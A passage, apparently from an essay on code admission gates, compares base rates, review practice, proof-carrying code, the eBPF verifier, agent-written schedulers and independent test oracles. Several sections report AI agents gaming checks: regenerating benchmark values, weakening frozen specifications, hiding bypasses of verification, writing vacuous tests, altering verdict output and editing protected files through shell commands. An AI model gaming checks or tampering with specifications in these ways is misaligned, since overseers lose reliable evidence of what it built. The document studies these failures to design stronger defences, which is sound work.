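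These reports show that local production is not sufficient grounds for admitting code, but they cannot establish how often ordinary generated code is harmful. The two sets of cybersecurity incidents happened under reduced safeguards, in evaluations that called for attacks. The accounts also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI (2026) said in a July 29 update to its first disclosure that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account, and that METR and Redwood Research were working on an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

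The premises give good grounds for refusing to admit local code on less evidence than other code. They are less helpful in deciding whether to require extra evidence for outside code. However, a gate cannot treat these as separate questions, because requiring more evidence for code from one origin means requiring relatively less for code from all the others.

### When origins differ in base rates

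The most serious objection to uniformity is that bad artifacts may be more common from one origin than from another. If so, two artifacts from different origins that pass the same check are not equally likely to be safe. The gate should then use all available evidence, including origin, just as a doctor considers how common a disease is when interpreting a positive test.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let b be the share of bad artifacts from an origin before the check. The check catches a share s of the bad artifacts and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. Among all artifacts submitted from this origin, the share that is bad and passes is b(1 − s), and the share that is good and passes is (1 − b)(1 − f). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the odds that an admitted artifact is bad:

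b(1 − s) / [(1 − b)(1 − f)] = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − s) / (1 − f)]

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

Suppose the check catches 95 percent of bad artifacts and wrongly rejects 2 percent of good ones. Passing it then multiplies the odds that an artifact is bad by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.051. The table below applies this to 10,000 adapters from each of two origins, using invented base rates of 1 and 10 percent for bad adapters.

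| | Engineers (1% bad) | Registry (10% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad adapters submitted | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad adapters admitted | 5 | 50 |
| Good adapters admitted | 9,702 | 8,820 |
| Share of bad among those admitted | about 0.05% | about 0.56% |

The check makes both groups much safer, but the odds for the registry adapters are 11 times those for the engineers' adapters both before and after it, because the check multiplies both by the same factor.

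That difference can change the right decision. Suppose an adapter is worth $200 to the company and a bad one costs $100,000. The expected loss from an admitted adapter is about $52 if it came from an engineer and $564 if it came from the registry. A gate that uses origin admits the engineers' adapters and refuses the others. On these assumptions, a uniform gate with the same evidence does worse, because it must either admit both groups and lose money on average on the registry adapters, or refuse both and give up the benefit of the engineers' adapters.

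The problem arises when the gate checks a single copy of the invoice adapter and its decision would change if the label named another author. The objection doesn't apply when the gate checks the three identical copies together, since they are either all good or all bad.

A check that catches every bad artifact would also remove the problem, because when s equals 1 the posterior odds are zero whatever the base rate was. Origin therefore remains informative unless the check is complete for the property at issue. Krentsel and colleagues describe an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, as assessing a program against written requirements and a model of the environment in which it will run. Tests may miss a violation of those requirements. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a sound proof can rule out such violations, provided that the proof system and the components it relies on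 are correct. If such a proof shows that the invoice adapter never deletes a ledger entry, knowing who wrote the adapter gives no further information about whether it will.

The same proof cannot establish that the requirements express what people want or that the environment model matches reality. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the values its clients supply. An engineer who knows the business may be less likely to make this mistake, so the code's origin can still help predict such errors. Krentsel and colleagues stress that such gaps are decades old and also affect software written by people.

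Where completeness isn't possible, a uniform gate can apply a check strict enough for the worst origin it expects. Assuming that the check still rejects 2 percent of good artifacts, bringing the registry adapters down to 0.05 percent would require it to catch about 99.55 percent of bad ones instead of 95 percent, and so let through one eleventh as many. Uniformity would then add work, because the engineers' adapters would go through a stricter check than they need.

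Restricting privileges can reduce that price. If a daily limit on ledger entries cut the possible loss from $100,000 to $5,000, the expected losses for the two groups after the original check would be about $3 and $28. Both are below the $200 benefit, so the gate could admit both groups under the same rule. Origin would still predict which adapters were more likely to be bad, but it would no longer affect the decision.

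Base rates are also harder to use in practice than in the calculation. The company can count the bad adapters it caught but not the ones it missed. A category such as "public registry" covers both a library that thousands of companies have used for years and a package that someone uploaded yesterday. To use origin well, a gate would need much finer categories, each with enough past cases to estimate a rate.

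The rates also depend on the policy, so a lighter check on engineers' code can remove the advantage that justified it. Suppose the lighter check catches only half the bad artifacts. With the original base rate of 1 percent, about 0.51 percent of the engineers' admitted adapters would be bad, almost the same share as among registry adapters after the full check. Attackers would also have more reason to take over an engineer's account. If that raised the base rate to 2 percent, about 1 percent of the engineers' admitted adapters would be bad, nearly twice the registry's share.

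The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well for both origins. This may be wrong for generated code, because agents can produce and test candidates much faster than people and keep adjusting them until they pass. If each bad version independently has a 5 percent chance of passing, an agent that submits 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. A uniform gate can use the number of attempts, and whether the producer could see the tests, as evidence. An adapter that a person revised 20 times against the same tests would then get the same scrutiny.

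These replies remove the need to consider origin only for properties that the gate can check completely and for artifacts that can do little damage. When the evidence for a powerful artifact is incomplete, a system with a uniform rule must either take on the burden of the stricter standard or exclude the artifact.

### How reviewers treat human and AI code

Many software developers already demand more of AI code than of human code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others review before accepting. Each participant answered matched questions about both human-authored and AI-authored requests.

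When asked how they verify complex logic, 50.9 percent of respondents chose an option describing stricter scrutiny for AI code than for human code. In a separate question, 61.1 percent said they require more evidence, 27.6 percent about the same and 11.3 percent less. Another question concerned part of a change that was probably correct but that the reviewer could not verify in time. For human code, 19.4 percent would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9 percent for AI code.

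The participants also reported relying on different evidence for human and AI code. For human code, 41.0 percent said tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them to approve, compared with 23.8 percent for AI code. The share who wanted to reason through all critical cases themselves was 28.5 percent for human code and 55.2 percent for AI code. Some participants explained that generated tests can be superficial and need checking too. For human code, 52.6 percent said they sometimes trusted the author's reasoning, while 15.0 percent said they trusted AI output if its tests passed, although the different wording makes this comparison less direct.

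Judged by a uniform rule, these answers could mean that people are too strict with AI code or too lenient with human code. The survey cannot settle this, because it recorded what people said they do and did not give them identical changes to judge. Participants may have been thinking of AI changes that were larger, less well tested or more often wrong. If so, some of their extra caution was a response to different evidence, which a uniform rule allows.

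Experiments that control for differences in the code give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labeled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led the developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In an earlier study, 37 students accepted changes labeled as a machine's work somewhat less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

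Tang and colleagues tested whether developers validate and repair code differently when they know that a model wrote it. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects partly written by GitHub Copilot. Every part that the participants had to validate and repair contained errors, such as a lion with feathers instead of fur in a zoo-management program. The researchers told only 14 of the participants that Copilot had written the code. They recorded eye movements and actions in the editor, and asked about mental workload after each task.

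The informed participants searched more and did better at finding and repairing errors, but they reported a higher workload. This is evidence against hiding the code's origin from human reviewers. In the calculation above, disclosure appears to have raised s, the share of bad code that reviewers caught. The study could not measure whether it also raised f, the share of good code rejected, because every part the participants judged contained an error. A general warning that the code might contain errors could have produced the same extra attention, but no group received one.

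A uniform gate can work with reviewers who know where the code came from if it requires them to complete the same checks every time. For the invoice adapter, it could require the reviewer to run the tests, trace what happens to a duplicate invoice and confirm that no operation deletes ledger entries. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the adapter may also look for invented packages. The gate would still require all three checks for the engineer's copy, even if the reviewer has trusted that engineer's work for years.

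### The cost of checking everything

Uniform checking could become too much work if every artifact needed as much scrutiny as a payment system. People would wait for approval of trivial scripts or bypass the checks. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgment and realistic evaluation to become the main bottlenecks as code becomes easy to write. They also doubt that more reviewing agents can replace people, since those agents may work from the same incomplete requirements.

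The usual reply is to require more evidence for artifacts that request more authority. Brandes's model for software from outside an institution does this with four scores, each from 0 to 3. One measures authority, which is what the artifact can affect. The other three measure custody, which is how firmly the institution controls what enters, how it enters and how it can be removed.

| Score | Authority | Identity | Path of entry | Removal |
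|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not run | Content can change at any time | Direct download from the internet | No inventory or means of blocking |
| 1 | Runs locally or in tests, without sensitive credentials | Has a name, but content can change without review | A developer's own download, with limited checks | Manual removal from known places |
| 2 | Reaches source code, internal systems or limited secrets | Fixed version or content | Internal mirror or approved catalog | Central blocking or replacement |
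| 3 | Can affect production, credentials or regulated work | Fixed content supported by signatures, provenance or similar controls | Governed process with scans, approval and logs | Fast removal with an audit record |

Under Brandes's rule, an institution can admit an artifact directly only if

min(identity, path of entry, removal) ≥ authority.

The rule uses the lowest custody score because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, pinning an adapter's exact version does not help the company remove it if nobody knows which machines run it.

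The registry's invoice adapter can write to the company's ledger, so its authority is 3. Suppose its content is fixed, it comes through an internal mirror and the company can block it centrally. These controls give it custody scores of 2, but it needs 3s. The company could strengthen all three controls, or it could let the adapter write only to a draft ledger, from which an accountant posts the entries. If the company judges that this reduces the adapter's authority to 2, the existing controls are sufficient. A helper that extracts text in a sandbox without credentials would have an authority of 1 and pass easily.

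This can save a lot of review time. In another invented example, an agent writes 50 components in a day, and a full review of each would take an hour, or 50 hours in total. If 40 components have little authority and need one minute each, eight need ten minutes each and two need the full hour, the total is four hours. Most of the savings come from matching the review to what a component can touch, and none depend on who wrote it.

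Brandes developed the rule only for externally maintained artifacts, but a company could extend it to generated ones. A helper that an agent saves in its workspace would score poorly if the agent can overwrite it at any time, no gate checks the file before a program loads it, and nobody keeps an inventory. It could fail even at authority 1, so the extended rule would stop a component that a trust zone admits automatically.

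Custody scores cannot replace evidence about behavior. A harmful adapter could score 3 in every column if it had fixed content, a fully logged path of entry and a fast removal procedure. The highest identity score may also include trust in the publisher, which would make origin part of the decision again. Brandes, an independent researcher, applied the model to several kinds of software in a comparative case analysis and describes a larger validation study as future work. The rule is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but nobody has shown that its thresholds prevent harm.

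A gate that requires more evidence for components with more authority should score the combined authority of components that can pass data to each other. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the stricter checks, even unintentionally, by dividing a program into small parts. For example, one helper may read invoices, another may compress files and a third may send messages. Each has little authority, but together they can send the company's invoices to an outsider. OpenAI describes a similar problem with its long-running model, where individually acceptable steps could add up to an outcome that nobody would approve.

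### Who answers for an artifact

Another objection is that origin should count because it determines whether anyone will be answerable for the code after admission. The engineer who wrote the invoice adapter can explain why it rounds amounts in a certain way, repair it next month and answer for an error in the accounts. A model cannot take responsibility in this sense, and the maintainer of a registry package may have no obligation to the company.

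Among the surveyed reviewers, 29.3 percent named unclear ownership as a leading reason to stop reviewing an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6 percent for a human-authored one. When deciding how much to trust AI-authored changes, 57.5 percent considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the model, while 32.3 percent considered the reputation of the AI tool. Many reviewers seem to have been looking for a person who was responsible for the generated code.

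A uniform rule can require an accountable person for every artifact. Fahad and colleagues argue that, because people and AI now write code together, nobody can take its origin on trust. They propose that every change be signed and tied to a verified identity, whether a person or a model wrote it. Some software projects already have similar policies. According to Rahman and colleagues, these generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

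The answerable person need not be the author. An accountant or engineer could sponsor any of the three invoice adapters by agreeing to handle errors, arrange repairs and decide when to withdraw it. The gate may check that the sponsor is entitled to grant access to the ledger, since a summer intern should not be able to approve access to the company's accounts. But it should not accept weaker tests because of a sponsor's seniority, since that would again substitute a person's reputation for evidence about the artifact.

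The requirement to name a sponsor can easily become a formality, as individual approvals do when there are too many. Repository studies that Rahman and colleagues cite report that many agent-generated pull requests receive no human review. A named sponsor makes it clear whom to ask after a failure, but does little to prevent one unless that person has the time to examine the artifact and the knowledge to judge it.

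The sponsor also needs control. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues for assigning responsibility only where control exists, and distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action. If an engineer rejects the invoice adapter in a review tool but the agent can still load it from the workspace, the engineer is answerable for code they could not stop the agent from loading.

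## Proofs and static verifiers that take no account of the author

A gate could ignore an artifact's origin if it had a complete check, and proofs and static verifiers come closest to one. Both are meant to cover every input a program could receive, but only for the properties they address. A static verifier does this by analyzing the program without running it.

### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that a program's producer attach a formal proof that the program obeys the host's rules. The host checks the proof before running the program.

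The host first publishes a safety policy, which specifies what a program may assume when it starts, when each operation is safe, and which rules of logic a proof may use. The producer derives a verification condition from the program and the policy. This condition is a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer then proves the formula and sends the program and the proof to the host. The host derives the condition again from the program it received, and a small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

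Suppose part of the invoice adapter reads item i from a table of n amounts. Each amount takes up 8 bytes, and the table starts at address b. The policy allows reads only inside the table, which ends at b + 8n. The program reads the item only after testing that i < n. The host derives this condition for all whole numbers i and n from zero upwards:

if i < n, then b + 8i + 8 ≤ b + 8n.

The proof is short. For whole numbers, i < n means that i + 1 ≤ n, and multiplying by 8 and adding b gives the result. If the producer leaves out the test, the host derives the same condition without the "if" part. That version is false when i equals n, so it has no valid proof. (A real policy would also have to deal with numbers too large for the machine.)

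The producer can find the proof by any method, including asking a language model, because a faulty proof fails the check. A harmless program's proof also fails if it is attached to a harmful program, because the host derives the condition to be proved from the program it will run. If someone alters the program in transit and the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The three identical copies of the adapter would get the same result, and one proof would serve them all.

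The host still has to trust the policy, the code that derives the condition, the checker with its rules of logic, and the processor. The code that derives the condition relies on a model of what each machine instruction does. The host doesn't have to trust the producer or the producer's tools.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF system uses a static verifier to admit small programs that come without a proof. These programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine or expose its memory. Engineers use them to filter network traffic, measure performance and enforce security policies.

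*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes eBPF as of Linux 6.7. When someone tries to load a program, the kernel analyzes its bytecode, the instructions for a simple virtual machine. If the analysis cannot establish that the program is safe, the kernel refuses to load it. Otherwise, it translates the program into machine instructions, and the user can attach the program to an event such as the arrival of a network packet.

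The verifier first maps the routes through the program and rejects it if any instructions are unreachable. It then simulates the possible paths without real data. It tracks whether each of the 11 registers, which hold the program's current values, contains a number or a pointer (a memory address). It also tracks the possible range of each number and the type and size of the memory behind each pointer. At a branch whose outcome it cannot determine, it follows both paths. It stops following a path when it reaches a state equivalent to one it has already found safe, and it rejects the program if the number of instructions examined exceeds a limit.

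Take a program that counts packets by sender and keeps the counts in a table. An earlier part of the program has copied the sender's address into `sender`. The next lines are:

```c
count = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&counts, &sender);
*count += 1;
return XDP_PASS;
```

The first line gets a pointer to the sender's count, the second adds one to the count, and the third lets the packet continue. If the table has no entry for this sender, the lookup returns null instead of a valid address, and the second line would try to use it.

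The verifier rejects the program before any packet arrives. It labels the result of the lookup as a table value or null, and the second line uses that result without first ruling out null. How Tech, a blog on systems programming, gives the error as `R0 invalid mem access 'map_value_or_null'`, where R0 is the register that holds the result. The kernel's tests, in Debian's *verifier_value_or_null.c*, include a faulty program that must produce the same error for another register.

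The repair is a test for null:

```c
count = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&counts, &sender);
if (count == NULL)
    return XDP_PASS;
*count += 1;
return XDP_PASS;
```

The verifier now follows two paths from the test. On one, the result is null and the program ends. On the other, the label changes to a table value of known size, and the addition stays within that value. The verifier therefore accepts the program.

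A programmer who is certain that every sender has an entry must still include the test, because the verifier cannot use that knowledge. The kernel developer Daniel Xu proposed a series of patches that would waive the test for some lookups.

### What passing the verifier establishes

The verifier aims to guarantee that a program uses only memory it is entitled to, finishes running, and releases any memory and locks it acquires. It also prevents programs from leaking kernel data. For example, a program may read from its stack, or working memory, only after writing to it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. The same rules apply to every author, and no program needs its own specification.

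None of the rules concern whether a program is useful. The repaired counter is safe, but it never adds an entry to its table. If the table starts empty and no other program fills it, every lookup returns null and the program never counts a packet. Even if the table had entries, two processors handling packets from the same sender could both read a count of 7 and write 8, so one packet would go uncounted. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that the verifier doesn't look for such conflicts in a program's own tables because they cannot damage the kernel.

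A safe program can still be unwanted. The sample program in Gbadamosi and colleagues drops all incoming IPv4 traffic that uses UDP, one of the internet's basic protocols. That may be a sensible defense during an attack, but at other times it could cut off services that people need.

The Linux verifier rejects some safe programs, especially those with branches inside loops, because the number of paths grows until it exceeds the limit. A bug in the analysis can also let an unsafe program through. Researchers have proved parts of the verifier correct, including its method for tracking partly known numbers, but Gbadamosi and colleagues found no proof that covers all of it. Developers also change the verifier with every kernel release. In Necula's scheme, the producer does the difficult work of finding a proof and the host only checks it, whereas Linux does the whole analysis itself and so depends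 on a much larger and less stable piece of software.

### Why loading still requires privileges

If the eBPF verifier were complete and correct, Linux could let any user load eBPF programs without endangering the kernel. By default, only users with special permissions can load them. According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, attackers repeatedly exploited eBPF bugs from ordinary accounts, and the developers responded by disabling unprivileged loading.

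Gupta (2021) gives a more specific reason in *bpf*, the patch that made this change for Linux 5.16. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and runs the next instructions before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the memory accesses can leave traces in the processor's cache from which an attacker can infer secrets. A program can therefore be safe on every path it actually takes and still leak data through a path the processor ran on a wrong prediction. Gupta also notes that many Linux distributions had already disabled unprivileged loading.

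An administrator can switch it back on. The setting comes from an earlier patch (Borkmann, *bpf*), which also mentions a narrower permission, CAP_BPF, as an alternative. Gbadamosi and colleagues add that loading networking or tracing programs requires further permissions.

Linux may therefore accept a program from one account and refuse the identical program from another. The kernel checks who loads a program, not who wrote it, so an administrator can load one that came from an agent or a public registry. In practice, trust in the person loading the program compensates for what the verifier may miss, which is consistent with the base-rate argument. The restriction does not protect against an agent that runs with an administrator's permissions, because that agent can load anything the verifier accepts.

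### Kernel schedulers written or chosen by models

The kernel's scheduler decides which task runs on which processor and for how long. Since version 6.12, Linux's sched_ext framework has accepted schedulers written as eBPF programs. A model can now write a scheduler, and the verifier can check it like any other eBPF program.

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked the coding agent Claude Code to write, without special support, a scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. One of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's default on some workloads.

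SchedCP puts more checks between the agent and the kernel. After the kernel's verifier, a second static analysis looks for scheduling faults such as starvation, in which a task never gets to run. SchedCP then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. If it passes, SchedCP introduces it gradually and reverts the change if performance falls.

Using SchedCP, an agent chose and configured existing schedulers so that a test machine compiled the Linux kernel 1.79 times as fast as with the default scheduler. In a test on eight batch workloads, the agent wrote a new scheduler that reduced average latency by 20 percent. On another benchmark, the agent's first choice performed poorly, and it needed three rounds of feedback to find a better one. Zheng and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary, with three runs per case.

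Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, had models write a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, main workload and competing background job. If the only goal were a fast main workload, the model could succeed by starving the background job. For services that need quick responses, MorphSched therefore accepts a scheduler only if

L ≤ αL₀ and T ≥ ρT₀.

Here L is the main workload's 99th-percentile latency, which reflects the slowest responses, and T is the background work completed per second. L₀ and T₀ are their values under the default scheduler. The factor α sets the required improvement, and ρ sets the share of background work that must continue.

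Across 120 combinations, the generated schedulers improved the main measure by an average of 26.5 percent over the default. Some reduced the slowest response times but increased average latency by up to 8.7 percent.

In a selection of cases with 69 attempts, 12 schedulers failed to compile or pass verification, 33 passed but missed the performance target, and 24 met all the requirements. So 58 percent of the schedulers that passed the verifier missed their target, though they were not necessarily slower than the default. Zhang and colleagues state that their checks do not prove correctness and that production use would need stronger ones.

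*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) gives the agent much less freedom. Engineers prepare a library of schedulers, and the kernel verifies all of them when it loads the library. While the system runs, the agent can only write a number that selects one of them. Switching takes 920 nanoseconds, compared with seconds to minutes for compiling and verifying a new scheduler.

This makes many of the agent's errors harmless. In one test, a small language model had to choose between scheduler 0 and scheduler 1. In 16 of 48 cases it gave an invalid answer, such as "3" or "0.3". When the researchers deliberately selected an empty slot, all 60,217 scheduling calls fell back to Linux's default method of choosing a processor. The kernel's safety does not depend on whether a person, a model or a random generator chose the number.

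It does affect performance, however. With a stronger prompt, three small models always gave a valid number, but each gave the same number under high and low load, so they were right only half the time. In the paper's main performance test, a controller that already had the correct answer, rather than a model, switched between a scheduler for fast responses and one for background work. It nearly matched the first scheduler's response times and completed 97 percent as much background work as the second. That is the most a perfect chooser could achieve with these two schedulers, and nobody has yet shown that a model comes close.

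A scheduler can satisfy every rule in the verifier and still give the processor to the wrong task. Someone would have to define good scheduling for the workload before a proof could rule this out. MorphSched and SchedCP measure performance instead, and their results apply only to the conditions tested.

### Verified checkers built by agents

AI agents may greatly reduce the effort of proving properties that people can specify. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a system in which agents wrote every proof and line of code, and a person reviewed only the specifications. The agents produced checkers for the answers of automated solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true.

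Many program verifiers depend on such solvers. Verus, a verifier for Rust, translates a program and its specification into formulas that describe possible violations. It accepts the program if the solver z3 reports that none of these formulas can be true. Anyone can check a solution by inserting its values, but a bare report that no solution exists includes nothing to check, so an error in the solver can make a faulty program look proven.

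A certificate solves this problem by listing the steps that lead to the answer. For example, a solver may claim that no values of x and y satisfy all four of these statements:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has only two steps. If x were false, statement 1 would require y to be true and statement 2 would fail, so x must be true. With x true, statement 3 requires y to be true, and statement 4 fails. The certificate lists the statements to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be small enough to verify.

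In Philipp's system, most types of certificate have two checkers, written by separate agents and verified with different proof tools. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus relied on for 20 packages of Rust code. Three of the packages contained the new checkers, and the other 17 were examples by Philipp or an agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other people's code. Verus's translation of Rust programs also still had to be trusted, except for its final step.

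Testing against the new checkers and other independent references exposed errors in established tools. The proof checker drat-trim read the number -010 in base 8, as -8, so it accepted a proof that a formula with a valid solution had none. The solver Sundance ignored commands that removed part of its input, so it produced a correct proof about the wrong problem. A certificate is useful only if the checker compares it with the problem the user submitted, just as Necula's host derives the verification condition from the program it received.

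### When the evidence looks convincing but is wrong

Philipp concludes that agents can produce convincing evidence for incorrect software as easily as they can produce verified software. In one example from his own project, a component that checked the translation into formulas reported full success in every round of testing, but four of the six independent reviews found faults in the language description it relied on. In one of these reviews, the reviewer built an input that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false claim.

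Another component passed its agents' tests, but the tests were weak. When a reviewer introduced 18 deliberate errors, 15 went undetected, including one that replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". In a third case, a modified checker printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. It still passed verification because the proof covered the calculation but not the printed message.

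Philipp cannot tell from his data which failures were honest mistakes and which were attempts to game the checks, but his remedy is the same for both. An agent's reports about its own work do not count as evidence, and a separate agent repeats every check from a clean start. A uniform gate could apply the same rule to human producers. Philipp's agents were only partly independent of each other, because nearly all of them used the same model and may have shared its blind spots.

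### Protecting the specification from the generator

A proof gives no assurance if the generator can change what must be proved. Suppose the invoice adapter must never delete a ledger entry. An agent that cannot prove this might weaken the specification to cover only entries from before 1900, or add a false assumption, from which any conclusion follows. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to pass a verifier in this way.

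Philipp's system freezes the specification after review, and the software environment blocks the implementing agents from changing it. He tested this and other safeguards by inserting known defects and recording which ones passed.

| Attack | Defects inserted | Passed at first | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 | not repeated |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
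| Hidden way around verification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checker stopped every false proof, but the ordinary software around it let most of the other defects through. For example, the environment stopped agents from changing a specification with the editing tools but not with shell commands. The repairs stopped all the defects in the catalog, though Philipp notes that new variants might still get through.

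The safeguards also ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still use a language such as Python to change a protected file and the record meant to reveal the change. For the invoice adapter, the company should therefore keep the specification and the gate under a separate account, where the accounting agent cannot change them.

### The gap between specification and intent

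Protecting a specification prevents tampering but doesn't make it correct. Philipp's specification for one checker requires that the checker never accept a false proof. A checker could satisfy it and still secretly reject certain valid proofs or copy its input to an outsider.

The invoice adapter could have the same problem. Suppose its specification requires that it never delete an entry and that every entry it adds match an invoice in the folder. An adapter that does nothing satisfies both conditions. The company could also require exactly one entry for each invoice, but the adapter might still post the entries to the wrong account or send copies of the invoices elsewhere. Somebody has to think of another condition for each omission.

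Reviewing specifications is still far less work than reviewing all the code. In Philipp's project, the person had about 5,100 lines of specification to review, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and checker code. But nearly 10,000 other lines, including the code that reads input files, also had to be trusted, although no person had reviewed them. Published standards can be wrong too, and the project found a misplaced parenthesis in one definition.

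Even a proof against a complete specification would not stop the adapter from booking a forged invoice that someone had placed in the folder.

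## Tests, scans and trial runs as grounds for admission

Few artifacts come with a proof, and a verifier cannot prove what a model will do with the written instructions in an agent skill, so most gates must rely on weaker evidence. A test runs the artifact on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A scan searches the artifact's files for signs of harm without running them. In a trial run, the artifact does its work in a sandbox while other software records its actions.

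| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passed test | The results were as expected for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and whether the expected results were right |
| Clean scan | The files contain nothing the scanner recognizes as harmful | Harm that the scanner doesn't recognize |
| Clean trial run | The artifact did nothing forbidden during that run | Its behavior with other inputs or in another environment |

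Suppose the agent's invoice adapter books an invoice twice when a supplier sends it again under a new file name. A scan for malicious code would find nothing, and a trial run with one copy of each invoice would also miss the fault. A test would reveal it only if the test's author thought of sending the same invoice under two file names and knew that the ledger should contain one entry.

### When the producer also writes the tests

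The oracle is the part of a test that determines whether a result is correct. It can be a fixed value, a rule such as "one entry per invoice", or a second program that calculates the answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, classifies oracles by the source of their authority. Two identical lines of test code can have different sources, since one may come from a written specification and the other from a model's guess. According to the review, an oracle's independence depends almost entirely on that source.

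Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured what happens when a model writes tests after writing faulty code. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five models and kept the hardest-to-detect fault for each task. Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the code caught about 14 percent of the faults, while tests it wrote in a new session, from only the task description, caught 25 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap.

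A model that sees the code tends to treat the code's behavior as correct. If the invoice adapter rounds amounts the wrong way, the model may calculate the expected amounts with the same error, and the test will pass. Common measures of test quality don't reveal this. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests written after the code ran 95 to 99 percent of its lines on average. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge test generators by whether their tests pass and cover the changed code, which rewards tests that confirm a fault.

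*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes two other ways a producer's own tests can mislead. An agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may end up with code that doesn't do what the tests were meant to check. Even an agent that understands the task and writes correct code may test only the cases it thought of. Those tests do no harm at first, but they may let a faulty later version through.

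### What an independent oracle requires

Sion and April adapt three conditions from a standard for verifying critical software. The verifier must not see the producer's conversation, explanations or tests. The producer's process must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Finally, the verifier must have no stake in the artifact passing. In their design, the verifier writes its first tests from the specification before it sees the code. If a test fails, the producer receives the input and the wrong result but not the test itself, so it can't tailor the code to the test.

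The researchers tried part of this design in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses. An agent wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, along with tests for each. A second agent used the same model but had not seen the first agent's conversation or tests. It wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the first agent's program. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults. Averaged over five runs, the first agent's tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults and the second agent's caught 95.4 percent. The two sets did equally well on 34 faults, so the difference came from the other 12. In a separate condition, an agent that wrote tests from the specification and never saw the program caught 90.6 percent.

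One of the 12 faults concerned repeated payments. The first agent's program recognized a repeated payment even after the user had logged in again, but its tests never covered that situation. Independent verifiers also exposed gaps in the specification. Working from it alone, they reported at least one unanswered question in 91 percent of runs.

A verifier from another AI company, following the same two steps as the second agent, caught only 85.1 percent of the faults. The experiment compared just one pair of models, so this result could reflect a difference in their ability. It still shows that using another company's model does not automatically make the evidence better.

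All 15 programs the agent wrote in the experiment were correct, so the experiment could measure wrong refusals but not how many faulty programs independent tests would have stopped. A gate that required every test to pass would have refused 14 of the 15. Many of those refusals came from a defect in the software that ran the tests, but after the researchers corrected it, the gate would still have refused 8 of the 15. Fewer than 1 percent of the second agent's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. If each test has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, a set of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. Sion and April therefore leave the final decision to a person, who can see which tests the producer disputes.

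An oracle can also be a separately written program. For *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had an AI agent write ten versions of a small authorization program from the same specification, each without access to the others. All ten matched a reference program on a set of chosen cases and 1,000 random requests. Di Santi presents this as evidence about the cases tested, not as proof that the programs are correct. A program that fails on one request in 1,000 would pass 1,000 random tests about 37 percent of the time. Random tests are even less likely to find a deliberate fault triggered only by one supplier's name.

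The engineer's adapter needs independent tests too. Sion and April note that the advice that programmers should not test their own programs long predates language models.

### Protocol-Driven Development

*Protocol-Driven Development* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes an admission rule that combines tests with other checks and applies regardless of who wrote the program. In the paper, a protocol, P = (S, B, O), is the full set of requirements. Its three parts are invariants, or conditions that must always hold.

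- Structural invariants (S) set the form of inputs and outputs. Each entry from the invoice adapter might need an invoice number, an amount and a currency.
- Behavioral invariants (B) state what must be true for every valid input, for example that processing an invoice a second time changes nothing.
- Operational invariants (O) limit what the program may use, such as files, network addresses, memory and time. The adapter might be limited to the invoice folder and the ledger.

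The rule about repeated invoices has a precise form. Let x be an invoice and s the state of the ledger. If the adapter f returns the result y and leaves the ledger in state s′, then running it again must give the same result and leave the ledger as it is:

if f(x, s) = (y, s′), then f(x, s′) = (y, s′).

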